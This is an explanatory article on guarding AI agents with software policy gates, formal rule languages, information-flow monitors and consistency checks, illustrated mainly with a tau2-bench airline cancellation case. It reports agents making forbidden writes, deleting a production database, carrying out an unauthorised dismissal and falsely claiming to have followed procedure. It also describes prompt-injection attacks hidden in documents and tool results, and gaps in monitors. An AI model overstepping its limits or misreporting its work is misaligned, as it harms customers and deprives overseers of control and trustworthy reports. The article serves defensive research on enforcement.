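# Factual consistency checking and system-level policy enforcement as controls on AI agent behaviour

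## What the two kinds of check do

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far, and the model returns either text for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with named arguments. The program runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the task ends or a limit stops the loop. Some tool calls only read data, such as a booking or a file. Others write, changing stored data or something in the outside world, and a write can be hard to undo. The trace is the stored record of a run, including its messages, calls and results.

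Developers use two kinds of check on such agents. Policy enforcement uses software outside the model to decide, before a write runs, whether the policy (the rules on what the agent may do) allows the write. Factual consistency checking compares what the agent tells a user, or gives as its reason for acting, with the documents and records the agent worked from.

### A cancellation the policy forbids

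Much of the research on both checks uses tau2-bench, a test suite built around simulated customer service and introduced in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025). One language model plays the agent and another plays the customer. In the airline part, the agent has six read tools, six write tools, a mock database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and a policy of a few pages in its prompt. On each turn, the agent may send a message or make a tool call, but not both.

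Under the cancellation policy, the agent must get the customer's user ID, the reservation ID and the reason for cancelling. If the customer has already flown any part of the trip, the agent has to hand the case to a human. Otherwise it may cancel if at least one of these is true: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason.

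Now suppose a customer booked an economy ticket two days ago, bought no insurance, has changed plans, and insists that a representative already approved the cancellation. None of the four conditions holds, and a representative's approval isn't one of them, so the agent should refuse. As the policy document states, the cancellation tool checks none of this, so the agent must make sure the rules apply before calling it. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call a tool like this policy-permissive, because it carries out any well-formed call, including one the policy forbids.

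*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a run in which the agent cancelled a reservation that the policy protected. The cancellation changed the database, the conversation ended politely, and an LLM judge (a second model that read the transcript and returned a verdict) passed the run.

### A rule in the prompt and a rule in software

In that run, the cancellation rule existed only as text in the model's prompt. The rule holds only if the model applies it correctly before every write, and no other part of the system detects a mistake. When Reddy and colleagues ran the airline tasks with a small model, gpt-4o-mini, 78% of the failures left the database in a wrong state without any tool returning an error.

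Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this arrangement "Pretty Please" policy enforcement. It is attractive because anyone can try to enforce any rule by typing it. To show the risk, she cites a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing. She blames the use of a soft mechanism, one that depends on a model's behaviour, where ordinary access control would have prevented the deletion. She doesn't claim that every rule can have a hard mechanism. A trained classifier is about the best available for "Prevent hateful speech", because that rule has no exact definition. But a prompt is a poor substitute for a hard mechanism when the rule is exact, as in "Do not write to this database".

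How poorly agents follow rules depends a great deal on the model. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) varied the phrasing of a rule and what the agent knew about its enforcement, and overall compliance ranged from 43.5% for one model to 89.5% for another. Some models followed the rule under almost any wording, while others traded it off against cost, deadlines and the user's wishes.

Long policies make the problem worse. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026) tested agents on office work governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages, and in July 2026 the best of 30 model configurations passed 36.2% of trials. That figure needs some care, because a trial failed if the agent missed any one of about thirteen criteria, most of which concerned required work rather than prohibitions. In one task, the handbook let only two named people authorise a dismissal, but a vice-president who was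 neither of them demanded one by email. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial the researchers examined. In one of those trials, a better memory for the rule would not have helped, because the model searched for an authorisation from the two named people, noted that none existed, and went ahead.

An enforced rule works differently because the model's output has to pass through it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user writes rules that allow or deny particular tools and commands, and the surrounding program applies them to each call. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions in the prompt shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the program allows. A rule that denies a whole tool removes it from the model's view, while a narrower rule leaves the tool available and blocks matching calls. TechTarget's *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning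 and execution* describes the general change as a move from "decide and act" to "decide, validate and then act".

In the airline case, code enforces the rule by checking each call to the cancellation tool. It looks up the reservation before the write and, if none of the rule's conditions holds, rejects the call and gives a reason. The customer's claim of an earlier approval has no effect because the code never takes it as input.

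The retail and airline tasks in tau2-bench allow a rough natural comparison. The retail tools check many of their own preconditions and return an error when a call fails them, whereas the airline tools mostly do not. Im tested two OpenAI models from 2025 with no gates in place and counted forbidden writes in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs. The tasks also differ, so the tools don't explain the whole gap, but one would expect fewer forbidden writes where the tools check more preconditions.

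### Consistency is not truth

A statement is factually consistent when a given source, either a text or a record, supports it. A statement can be consistent with its source but false, or true but unsupported by the source.

Suppose the airline customer did buy insurance, but a fault kept the purchase out of the database. The agent reads the record and tells her that she has no insurance. This statement is false even though it matches its source. A gate would make the same mistake, since it reads the same record. Now suppose the agent tells her that none of her flights has departed, without having looked any of them up. The statement may well be true, but a consistency check should flag it because nothing the agent had read supports it. Flagging a correct guess can look pedantic, but the agent's next guess will come from the same process and may be wrong.

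The result also depends heavily on what counts as the source. The customer has said in the conversation that a representative approved the cancellation. The claim "a representative approved this" is supported if the checker accepts the whole conversation as evidence, but not if it accepts only database records and the policy. The agent would do better to say "you told me that a representative approved this", which is consistent in either case.

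This kind of check is well suited to agents' reports of their own work. In a pharmacy task from *HANDBOOK.md*, the policy ruled out laboratory results more than six months old, and the result on file was one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request to the insurer without opening the file, then reported that it had worked "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure". A checker with access to the trace would have found no record of the agent opening the file, and so nothing to support that claim. *HANDBOOK.md* reports that nearly every failed run ended with the agent confidently claiming compliance.

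The two checks therefore apply at different points in the cancellation request. If the agent wrongly cancels the ticket and writes "I have cancelled your reservation, and the refund will arrive within 5 to 7 business days", its statements match the tool result and the policy, so a consistency check finds nothing wrong. Only the gate could have stopped the write. If the agent correctly refuses but falsely explains that the customer has already flown one leg, only the consistency check can catch the invented reason, because the gate doesn't run without a write. The checks overlap when the agent states its reason before it acts. If it says "She booked within the last 24 hours" and the booking date in the record contradicts this, the consistency check can flag the reason while the gate blocks the call.

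### Five kinds of error

The airline case is enough to sort the ways a run can go wrong.

| Error | What it looks like at the airline |
|---|---|
| Forbidden action | The agent cancels a ticket that meets none of the four conditions |
| Permitted but wrong action | The customer holds two business tickets and the agent cancels the one she wanted to keep |
| Required action not taken | The ticket qualifies and the customer confirms, but the agent refuses or never makes the call |
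| Unsupported statement | The agent tells the customer that she has flown a leg, and no record shows it |
| Unexplained decision | The agent cancels a ticket that happens to qualify, without having looked at the booking |

Policy enforcement is best suited to catching forbidden actions, and consistency checking to catching unsupported statements. The other three failures are less clearly suited to either check. A gate that tests only the cancellation conditions will let the agent cancel the wrong business ticket, because cancelling either one is allowed. TechTarget's essay describes the same problem in longer sequences, where every step can use a permitted tool and a valid action and still produce a result the business did not want. If the agent fails to act, a gate has nothing to intercept. A consistency check may catch the omission if the agent gives a false reason for refusing, or says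 that it has cancelled when it hasn't.

An unexplained decision is an action for which the agent stated no reason based on evidence it had when it acted. Tests that look only at outcomes miss such a decision when the outcome is correct. To catch it, a check must compare the agent's stated reasons with its trace, or at least require the agent to read a record before writing to it.

Im uses a coarser classification that needs no model. It checks whether the task called for a write and whether one happened, and assigns one of four labels: correct action, missed action, premature commitment (a write when the policy allowed none) or correct refusal. These labels identify forbidden and missing actions, but the wrong business ticket would be labelled a correct action, because that label means only that an expected write took place.

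### Counting a check's mistakes

A check can make mistakes in two directions, as counts from *ActPlane* (2026) illustrate. One system in its comparison was a pattern matcher, which compares the text of each tool call with fixed patterns. The matcher's results cover 190 judged cases.

| | Check objected | Check let it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 38 | 76 | 114 |
| No violation | 28 | 48 | 76 |

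The check missed 76 of 114 violations, a false negative rate of 67%. It blocked 28 of 76 acceptable cases, a false positive rate of 37%. Of the 66 cases it blocked in total, 38 were violations, a precision of 58%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were correct, is 45%. This figure is misleading because a check that blocked everything would score 60% on these cases, since 60% of them are violations. Balanced accuracy removes that effect by averaging the success rates on the two rows. The matcher caught 33% of the violations and passed 63% of the acceptable cases, so its balanced accuracy is 48%, slightly worse than a coin toss. The arithmetic is the same for a consistency checker, with unsupported claims in the top row and supported claims in the bottom one.

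Precision also depends on how common violations are. Violations made up 60% of these cases. If only one call in a hundred were a violation, the same two error rates would give a precision of about 1%, and nearly every objection would be a false alarm. Precision also differs between gates in a single system. Reddy and colleagues found 100% for one of their gates and 5% for another.

Im reports that the LLM judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all runs on task correctness. Human annotators had failed only about 43% of runs, so the judge passed roughly nine in ten of the bad ones.

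### How tau2-bench keeps score

Counting errors requires knowing the right answer for each task. tau2-bench supplies these answers for 50 airline tasks, 115 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. A later revision added banking, where the policy is a collection of documents that the agent has to search, according to documentation from the UK AI Security Institute. For an airline task, the main test compares the database at the end of the run with the database that the correct actions would have produced. Some tasks also test whether the agent gave the customer required information. When the agent should refuse a request, the correct actions include no write to the database, so any cancellation fails the run.

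Barres and colleagues also report how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task, since an agent that succeeds only sometimes is hard to deploy. In tests by Reddy and colleagues, gpt-4o-mini succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts but succeeded in all five attempts on only 8% of tasks.

Scoring by the final state ignores how the agent got there. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The benchmark gave the run full credit. *Soteria* counts the upgrade as a violation, along with the agent's failure to check whether the customer had already flown, and finds 29 violations across the 50 airline tasks when no guardrail is in place. The missing check is a fair complaint, and comparing final databases cannot detect it. The upgrade is more debatable.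 The policy lets customers change cabin on any unflown reservation and lets the agent cancel any business ticket, and it does not forbid upgrading a reservation in order to cancel it.

This kind of ambiguity affects the scores. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identified seven airline tasks where the policy leaves more than one defensible answer. The maintainers' next release, tau3-bench, changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including these seven. It revised the customers' instructions and the answer key but left the policy unchanged. Two tasks that depend on the same policy clause now have opposite answers, one allowing a workaround and the other refusing it. The problem was worse in the original benchmark, on which both releases are based. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in the grading or wording of 24 of its 50 tasks.

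The simulated customers also add noise. Barres and colleagues had people review 100 airline conversations, and the customer model had made an error in 47 of them. In 13, the error was serious enough to make the task impossible for the agent. A gain of a few points on the airline tasks can therefore come from the task release or the customer model as easily as from the check being tested. Runs can be compared fairly only if they use the same task release and the same simulated customer.

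## Turning a written policy into rules a machine can check

Suppose a shop's policy says "The refund agent may issue refunds under 200 dollars." Before software can enforce this, someone has to decide which caller counts as the refund agent, which tool issues refunds, which argument of that tool holds the amount, and what happens to calls the sentence doesn't cover.

Cedar, an open-source authorisation language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has a place for each of these decisions:

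```
permit (
  principal == AgentCore::OAuthUser::"refund-agent",
  action == AgentCore::Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-tools"
)
when { context.input.amount < 200 };
```

The principal is the identity that makes the request, and the action is the tool it wants to call. The resource is what the request acts on, here the gateway that leads to the shop's tools. The rule applies only if the condition after `when` is true. A refund of 150 dollars matches every part, so Cedar allows it. A refund of exactly 200 dollars doesn't meet the condition, and a call that deletes a customer's account doesn't match the action. Cedar denies both, even though no rule forbids them, because it denies any request that no `permit` rule matches.

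Cedar also has `forbid` rules. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`, and the order of the rules makes no difference. The shop could therefore ban refunds on orders older than 90 days without changing the rule above. AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, evaluates these rules at a gateway between the agent and its tools.

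Cedar compares values exactly, but the values may not be reliable. In one of AWS's examples, the customer's tier comes from a login token that the model can't alter, while the order quantity comes from the tool call, which the model wrote. A value written by the model does no harm in a refund limit, because the tool will pay out the same number that Cedar checked. It matters more in the 90-day rule, where AWS's version also takes the order date from the tool call. An agent that supplied a wrong date would pass unless the tool looked up the order itself.

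### Rules on a single call

The refund rule looks at one call at a time, as do most rules in *AgentSpec*, a language for constraining agents while they run. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, define a rule as a triple (η, P, E), where η is a triggering event, P is a set of predicates and E is a sequence of enforcement steps. When η occurs, the system evaluates each predicate on the user's request and the run so far. If all of them are true, it carries out E. The refund limit would look like this:

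```
rule @large_refund
trigger IssueRefund
check !amount_under_200
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Here `check` describes when a refund is a problem, not when it is allowed. The enforcement step pauses the agent until the user approves or stops the refund. Other enforcement steps end the run, have the model reconsider, or carry out a predefined action. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the agent must get the user's approval before it transfers money to anyone outside the family.

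AgentSpec allows any call that triggers no rule, while Cedar blocks any call that no rule permits. If the author forgets a rule, AgentSpec can let through a call that the written policy forbids. In Cedar, the same mistake blocks a call that the policy allows, and somebody will probably report it.

*Progent* (2025) also checks each tool call separately. Its rules allow or forbid a tool depending on the arguments, and can specify a fallback for blocked calls. People can write the rules in advance, or a model can write them for each request so that the agent can make only the calls the task needs. If a user asks the agent to send 50 dollars to a particular account, a suitable rule allows the payment tool only when that account is the recipient.

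The automatic version fails when the request leaves out a detail the rule needs. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested it in *NOMOS* on simulated banking tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. Attacks succeeded in 5.6% of runs, compared with 46.5% without any defence. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks involved two bill-payment requests that didn't name the payee's account. The rules derived from these requests couldn't specify the recipient, so they allowed the attacker's account number. Progent can also update its rules during a run, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a malicious tool result may cause it to loosen them.

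### Rules on the history of a run

An agent could issue fifty refunds of 190 dollars, and each would satisfy the refund rule. To stop this, the check needs a record of the refunds already issued during the run.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that uploads a harmless report to an outside site, then copies the company's confidential inventory over the report and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor should allow only the first, so no rule that checks only the command can work.

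Tether keeps a state (T, P, σ). T is a label for the information the agent has read so far, P is the agent's privilege level, and σ assigns a label to each file. In the simplest case there are two labels, with Public ranked below Sensitive. Leaving out some details, such as labels on directories, the main updates and the upload rule are:

```
read f:        T    := the higher of T and σ(f)
write f:       σ(f) := the higher of σ(f) and T
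copy f to g:   σ(g) := σ(f)
upload f:      allow only if σ(f) = Public
```

Copying changes the report's label to Sensitive, so the second upload fails. Passing the inventory through several temporary files makes no difference, because each copy keeps the label.

Tether works out what a command does by running it in a disposable copy of the file system and tracing its requests to the operating system. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if it doesn't, which causes some false alarms. Sistla and colleagues report false positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0% on two sets of coding tasks, and report that Tether blocked every attack it could trace and model.

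AgentCore also has a language, Dogwood, for rules that depend on an agent's earlier actions. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that can require an approval before a transfer, limit how often an action runs, or keep a running total under a budget. A running total would stop the fifty refunds if they all happened in one session, but an agent could still issue one refund in each of fifty sessions because the history covers only the current session.

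### Rules on where data came from

Tether reduces the past to a set of current labels. FORGE, the system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built, keeps a graph of the past. Each message, tool call and tool result is an event in the graph, and an edge joins two events when the earlier one may have influenced the later one. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language from database research. In the rules below, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

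```
Tainted(x) :- Untrusted(x).
Tainted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. The second rule is recursive, so the check can follow a chain of influence of any length. Two similar rules define `HasSecret`.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document, and the document contains a hidden instruction to email internal data to a stranger. The agent reads a confidential file and tries to send the email. FORGE blocks the email because it depends on both the document and the file. This rule would allow an email based on the supplier's document alone.

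Let E be everything that follows under the policy from the facts the system holds when action *a* is about to run. FORGE blocks *a* if E contains Deny(*a*) and allows it if E contains Allow(*a*) but not Deny(*a*). If E contains neither, the deployment's default applies.

The graph can also show which instance of an agent received an approval. In a drug-safety system with several agents, Palumbo and colleagues required each agent to get approval before querying a government database of drug labels. The rule traces the approval through the graph to check that it was given to this instance of the agent and not to one from an earlier session.

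FORGE's tracking is cautious, like Tether's. It treats each model reply as dependent on every message the model received, so one untrusted document taints everything the model writes afterwards. How many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete depends on the policy. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to enforce two policies on AgentDojo, a test suite that hides attacks in tool results. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under a policy that refused consequential calls whenever the context held untrusted content. It completed 62.5% under one that checked whether the user had requested the effect and where the call's target came from. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 1% of runs under either policy. Without FORGE, the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks, but 14.1% of attacks succeeded.

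### What blocking cannot do

Richer rules don't remove a limit on what a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it. Fred Schneider studied this limit in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), and Palumbo and colleagues summarise his work as showing that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

A safety property rules out some bad event. If a run breaks the property, some finite beginning of the run has already broken it, and nothing later can repair the violation. The airline's rule against cancelling a ticket that meets none of the four conditions is a safety property. The violation occurs at one identifiable call, and the monitor can refuse that call.

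A liveness property requires something to happen eventually, such as a customer with a qualifying ticket getting her cancellation. A monitor can't detect a violation after any finite number of turns, because the agent might still cancel the ticket on the next one. A deadline such as "within five turns" makes violations detectable, but a monitor that can only block calls still can't make the call that cancels the ticket.

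Policy authors can partly enforce a required step by making it a condition for a later one. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to block a coding assistant from running the command that publishes code until security scans had covered every recent edit. The agent can still skip the scans, but it can't publish unscanned code. This method doesn't work when there is no later action to block, such as when an airline agent wrongly refuses a cancellation and ends the conversation.

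Pure monitors can only block actions, but some systems can do more. AgentSpec can carry out a predefined action. In a driving example from Wang and colleagues, a rule resets the following distance when the vehicle ahead comes within 10 metres. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tracks each request's position in its workflow and steers the agent through missing steps before it attempts a write. This is harder than blocking. To complete a cancellation, for example, the system must either choose the right reservation itself or rely on the model to act on a reminder.

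### Having a model write the rules

Most companies keep their policies in documents, and translating them by hand is slow, so AgentCore lets an administrator describe a rule in English. A language model drafts the rule in Cedar, and a program checks the draft against the descriptions of the available tools to catch references to tools or arguments that don't exist. A second program looks for logical faults, such as a rule that permits everything, and the findings guide corrections. AWS says this loop makes the drafts significantly more accurate but gives no error rate, though researchers have measured error rates for similar systems.

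*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system that works in two steps. A model first matches passages of the airline policy to the tools they govern, and a model then writes a Python check for each tool. In the matching step, 88% of the passages GPT-4o selected were correct, but it found only 77% of those it should have. Its F1 score, which combines correctness and completeness, fell from 0.80 to 0.67 when the researchers appended irrelevant airline rules, and to 0.65 when they appended rules for a different business.

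Zwerdling and colleagues then ran the Python checks on 61 hand-written tests. The checks passed 82% on average when people had done the matching, and 75% when a model had. For the worst tool, the figure was 54%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The researchers' observation that an expert can strike out a wrong passage more easily than notice a missing one should hold for longer.

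*AgentSpec* reports a similar imbalance. The rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for a simulated household robot had 96% precision and 71% recall, so almost everything they flagged was hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. In a system that allows whatever no rule forbids, the robot can go on to cause the hazards that the rules miss.

Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, found an error that is easier to overlook. They translated the airline policy into constraints for Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. Their first attempt, in which a model wrote the constraints directly, was full of syntax errors. Feeding the errors back to the model produced valid code that left out essential rules. A specialised AWS tool then produced about 600 lines that covered around 95% of the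 policy, according to an LLM judge. This version still let forbidden cancellations through. Its rule for recent bookings had this form:

```
booked_within_24h  →  cancellation_allowed
```

The arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right". It places no constraint on a ticket booked two days ago. For such a ticket, Z3 asks whether `cancellation_allowed` could be true without contradicting anything, finds that it could, and lets the call through. The policy needs a statement that works in both directions:

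```
cancellation_allowed  ↔  booked_within_24h or airline_cancelled
                         or business_class or insurance_covers_reason
```

People often take "you may cancel if" to mean "only if", but a translator that works clause by clause can easily lose the "only". Cedar is safer here because it denies any action that no rule permits, so a rule with only the "if" would have worked as intended. Winston and colleagues repaired their rules by hand and concluded that people still need to review such translations for completeness.

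Yu and colleagues' system, NOMOS, uses the model for a smaller task, matching policy sentences to tools and to true-or-false conditions called predicates. People prepared 34 predicates in advance, across three kinds of customer service. The model does the matching five times, and ordinary code keeps the matches that appear in a majority of the runs. Each rule contains an identifier, a type, the tools it applies to, a predicate, and the policy sentence it came from. A "forbidden" rule blocks a call while its predicate is true, and a "precondition" rule blocks a call until its predicate is true.

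In the airline domain, 29 of the 79 candidate rules couldn't work as written, and in retail, 7 of the 53 couldn't. The retail policy required the agent to authenticate the user first. This became a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no conversation could have got past that step. In the airline domain, the model attached the confirmation requirement to read-only tools, so the agent would have needed the customer's approval to check a flight's status.

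NOMOS found these faults by comparing tool names and argument lists, without a solver or a second model. After repairs, rejections and merging duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. The check was still needed with a stronger model. One frontier model produced 91 candidate rules, 6 of which depended on an argument the tool didn't take. It also produced a rule that would have refused every call to all 14 airline tools.

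### What automated analysis can find

Cedar's analyser turns rules into formulas and reasons about every possible request. In AWS's examples, it detects a rule that can never apply, because it requires the customer's tier to be both Gold and Platinum, and a rule that always applies, because it requires the quantity to be either at least 100 or below 100. It can also find conflicts between rules. For example, a rule that permits refunds under 100 dollars for Gold customers has no effect if another rule forbids refunds under 500 dollars for Gold and Platinum customers.

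The analyser can also compare two versions of a policy. One of AWS's discount rules excludes limited-edition products. An edit adds a condition that limits the exclusion to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the extra condition makes the rule look stricter. The analyser reports that the new version is more permissive.

Other tools check whether a whole policy guarantees some stated requirement. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, have Z3 search for a counterexample, meaning a set of facts *r* and a verdict *v* that the policy P allows but the requirement A rules out:

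```
there exist r, v such that  P(r, v)  and  not A(r, v)
```

If no counterexample exists, the requirement holds in every case the model of the system can represent. Sistla and colleagues use the proof checker Lean similarly, for example to prove that a policy prevents network access after the agent has read a sensitive file. Palumbo and colleagues caution that such analyses aren't always complete for recursive Datalog rules.

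All these methods compare one formal statement with another, so they can miss mistakes made in translating the written policy. If someone types 2000 instead of 200 in the refund rule, the rule still applies in some cases but not all, and it conflicts with no other rule. An analyser would find the mistake only if someone had separately required that no refund reach 200 dollars. In *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a formal specification from the policy, then writes code with a proof that the code matches the specification. The proof can be sound even if the specification misstates the policy.

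One of the NOMOS rules reversed the meaning of the telecom policy it was based on. The policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the model turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The rule passed the structural checks because it named a real tool and a real condition. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rules over recorded conversations. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had succeeded.

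The other is an airline rule based on the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". It blocks the tool that updates flights whenever the ticket is basic economy. But the same tool also changes the cabin, which the policy allows for these tickets, so the rule blocks some permitted requests. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is broader than the sentence it came from.

Replaying old conversations can reveal rules that block too much, but not rules that are missing. The compiled retail rules didn't cover where a refund may go or whether an item may be exchanged for itself, and 21 of the 40 violations that got past the gate concerned those two clauses. The researchers' hand-written reference rules had also failed to catch such violations until an audit of 160 calls found them.

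Finding omissions requires comparing the rules with the original text. Palumbo and colleagues check that each requirement has at least one rule and that each rule has a requirement behind it. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) checks each translated rule against its source sentence, partly by translating the rule back into ordinary language. Oracle's outline of a similar design leaves final approval to the policy's authors. Each of these comparisons depends on a person or a model judging whether two texts mean the same thing. The 95% coverage figure for the faulty airline rules came from a model's judgement of this kind.

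### Rules that stored data cannot settle

A correct rule still needs facts. Some of the airline's rules depend only on records, while others depend on what somebody said.

| Airline rule | What the check has to examine |
|---|---|
| The customer booked within the last 24 hours | The booking time and the clock |
| The ticket is business class | The reservation record |
| The customer has not flown any part of the trip | The flight records |
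| The insurance covers the customer's reason | The insurance record, and the reason the customer gave |
| The customer confirmed the change | The conversation |
| The agent listed the details before asking for confirmation | The conversation |

The first three need no interpretation, but the insurance rule needs some. A database can show that the customer has insurance, but her reason for cancelling appears only in what she writes. If the insurance covers health problems and she writes that her mother is in hospital, someone has to decide whether that counts. FORGE's airline rules take the reason from the conversation, and *PolicyGuide* criticises an earlier version of the system for reducing dialogue to predicates or keyword matching.

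ActGov, a system by Zhang and colleagues, applies its rules to two kinds of facts. Some come directly from the system's state, such as whether an approval is still pending. For others, such as where an argument came from, a language model reads text and chooses from a fixed list of answers. Fixed code then applies the rules, so the same answers always produce the same verdict, but the model may have chosen the wrong answer.

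The solver-based airline system relies on a model even more heavily. Z3 handles the logic, but GPT-4o supplies the values by reading the conversation and the tool call. If GPT-4o gets the booking date wrong, Z3 will apply the rules to the wrong date. With this check in place, 29% of the agent's writes were still invalid, compared with about half without it. Winston and colleagues don't separate errors caused by misread values from errors caused by the rules. NOMOS avoids part of the problem by taking facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims.

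Code that checks for confirmation can easily detect a "yes", but it also needs a rule for how much that "yes" covers when the customer says it once after the agent has proposed three changes. Yu and colleagues scored the same airline conversations under two readings of the confirmation rule, with no gate in place. They found that 66.3% of writes broke the policy if each write needed its own "yes", and 36.8% did if one "yes" covered everything the agent had just proposed. The airline has to decide what its rule means, so better extraction wouldn't settle which figure is right.

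Developers can sometimes avoid interpretation by changing how they collect the facts. A customer can pick her reason from a list, or press a button that confirms one particular change, and the answer becomes a record that a gate can read. For rules where this won't work, some systems use a model as the check. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a verifier model reads the dialogue before each write.

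## Where the check sits and which actions pass through it

A check can enforce a rule only on the actions that pass through it. AgentCore applies the refund limit at its gateway, so the limit holds only for refunds that go through the gateway. Before relying on a check, a developer has to know which of the agent's actions it covers.

### The reference monitor

The US Air Force faced this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them might write programs to attack it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what the program's user may do.

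Anderson required that the monitor run on every access, that the programs it checks be unable to alter it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. If it is too large for that, nobody can confirm that it works correctly or always runs. If a system suspends the monitor for some program, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements. Anderson's example was a Honeywell operating system that suspended its memory checks while it did work for a user. This made the operating system part of the monitor, but at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify.

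Agent systems still do not fully meet these demands. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) acknowledges that its own monitor is only partly tamper-proof, and that the only part simple enough to verify is a text matcher with gaps. *Agenra* (2026) gets further on verification because the functions in its decision core have machine-checked proofs, but its users still have to trust the compiler, the software that runs the core, and the application's descriptions of its own tools.

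### One refund in three positions

Suppose an agent calls a refund tool with an order number and an amount of $150. The program that runs the agent receives this call directly from the model, so it is the first place to check the call. A check there can use the tool's name, its arguments, the conversation and the state of the run.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a program that works this way and answers each call with "allow", "ask the user" or "deny". It first applies fixed prohibitions. If the user has chosen read-only mode, it then refuses the refund, because a refund is a write. Otherwise it checks the restrictions for this run, the rules of the surrounding application and the rules of the current mode. If no rule matches a call to a known tool, Agentao runs the call unless the tool's description requires confirmation, in which case it asks the user. It refuses malformed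 calls and calls to unknown tools.

This position offers the least protection against tampering, because the check is part of the program that carries out the agent's actions. Jin and colleagues have to assume that this program and the application around it are trustworthy. The check also cannot detect what a tool does after it starts. *Kairos* (2026) describes monitors at this level as limited to the actions an agent declares.

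The second position is a gateway between the agent's program and the tools. It still receives the refund as a call to a named tool with named arguments, so it can compare the amount of 150 with the limit of 200. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), a security team can change the rules at such a gateway without editing the agent's code. But the gateway usually doesn't receive the conversation, so it can't tell whether the customer asked for a refund.

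*One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) measured what else gets lost. In Shaw's system, Oathpost, a single policy service takes requests from a wrapper inside the agent's program, a gateway, a network proxy, and a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call. Of 1,540 test cases, the gateway's design prevented it from carrying 317, in some cases because it had no field for the time a caller's credentials expire. The proxy could not carry 367 because of its design, and the hook could not carry 331. The test set-up ruled out several hundred more for the gateway and the hook. Where a position could carry a case, the verdict almost always matched the wrapper's, as expected when the same service makes every decision.

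On Shaw's laptop, the median decision took 39.5 milliseconds through the wrapper, 43.9 through the hook, 54.7 through the proxy and 91.8 through the gateway. The gateway took about 52 milliseconds longer than the wrapper, which runs inside the program. These delays don't matter much to an agent whose model takes several seconds per turn.

The third position is the operating system. A program has to ask the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, and each such request is a system call. At this level, the refund appears as a connection to a numerical address and port, normally with encrypted contents, and the tool's name, the order and the amount are no longer visible. Joos and Pradel (2026) point out in *AgentBouncer* that installing a software package and sending data to an attacker can look the same here. Their system therefore sends network traffic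 through a proxy that decrypts each request, which amounts to adding a gateway.

The operating system is a better place than the tool call to check coding agents, because one command can start other programs and change many files. In one of Joos and Pradel's tests, a tool described as only checking a patch also deleted a system file. Nothing in the tool call or its output revealed the deletion. One of the monitors they compared detected it, but stopped the program only after the file was gone. AgentBouncer intercepts system calls before the operating system carries them out, so it blocked the deletion, and the agent still finished its task.

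A system call doesn't show why a program is accessing a file. To recover the purpose, AgentBouncer gives a language model the user's task, the tool call and the agent's explanation, and has it judge whether the access is necessary and safe. Changing a user's shell settings may be right when the task is to add a directory to the command path, but not when it is to edit a README file. Tether, from Sistla and colleagues, recovers less of the purpose but needs no such judgement, because its rules refer only to a few basic actions such as reading, copying and uploading.

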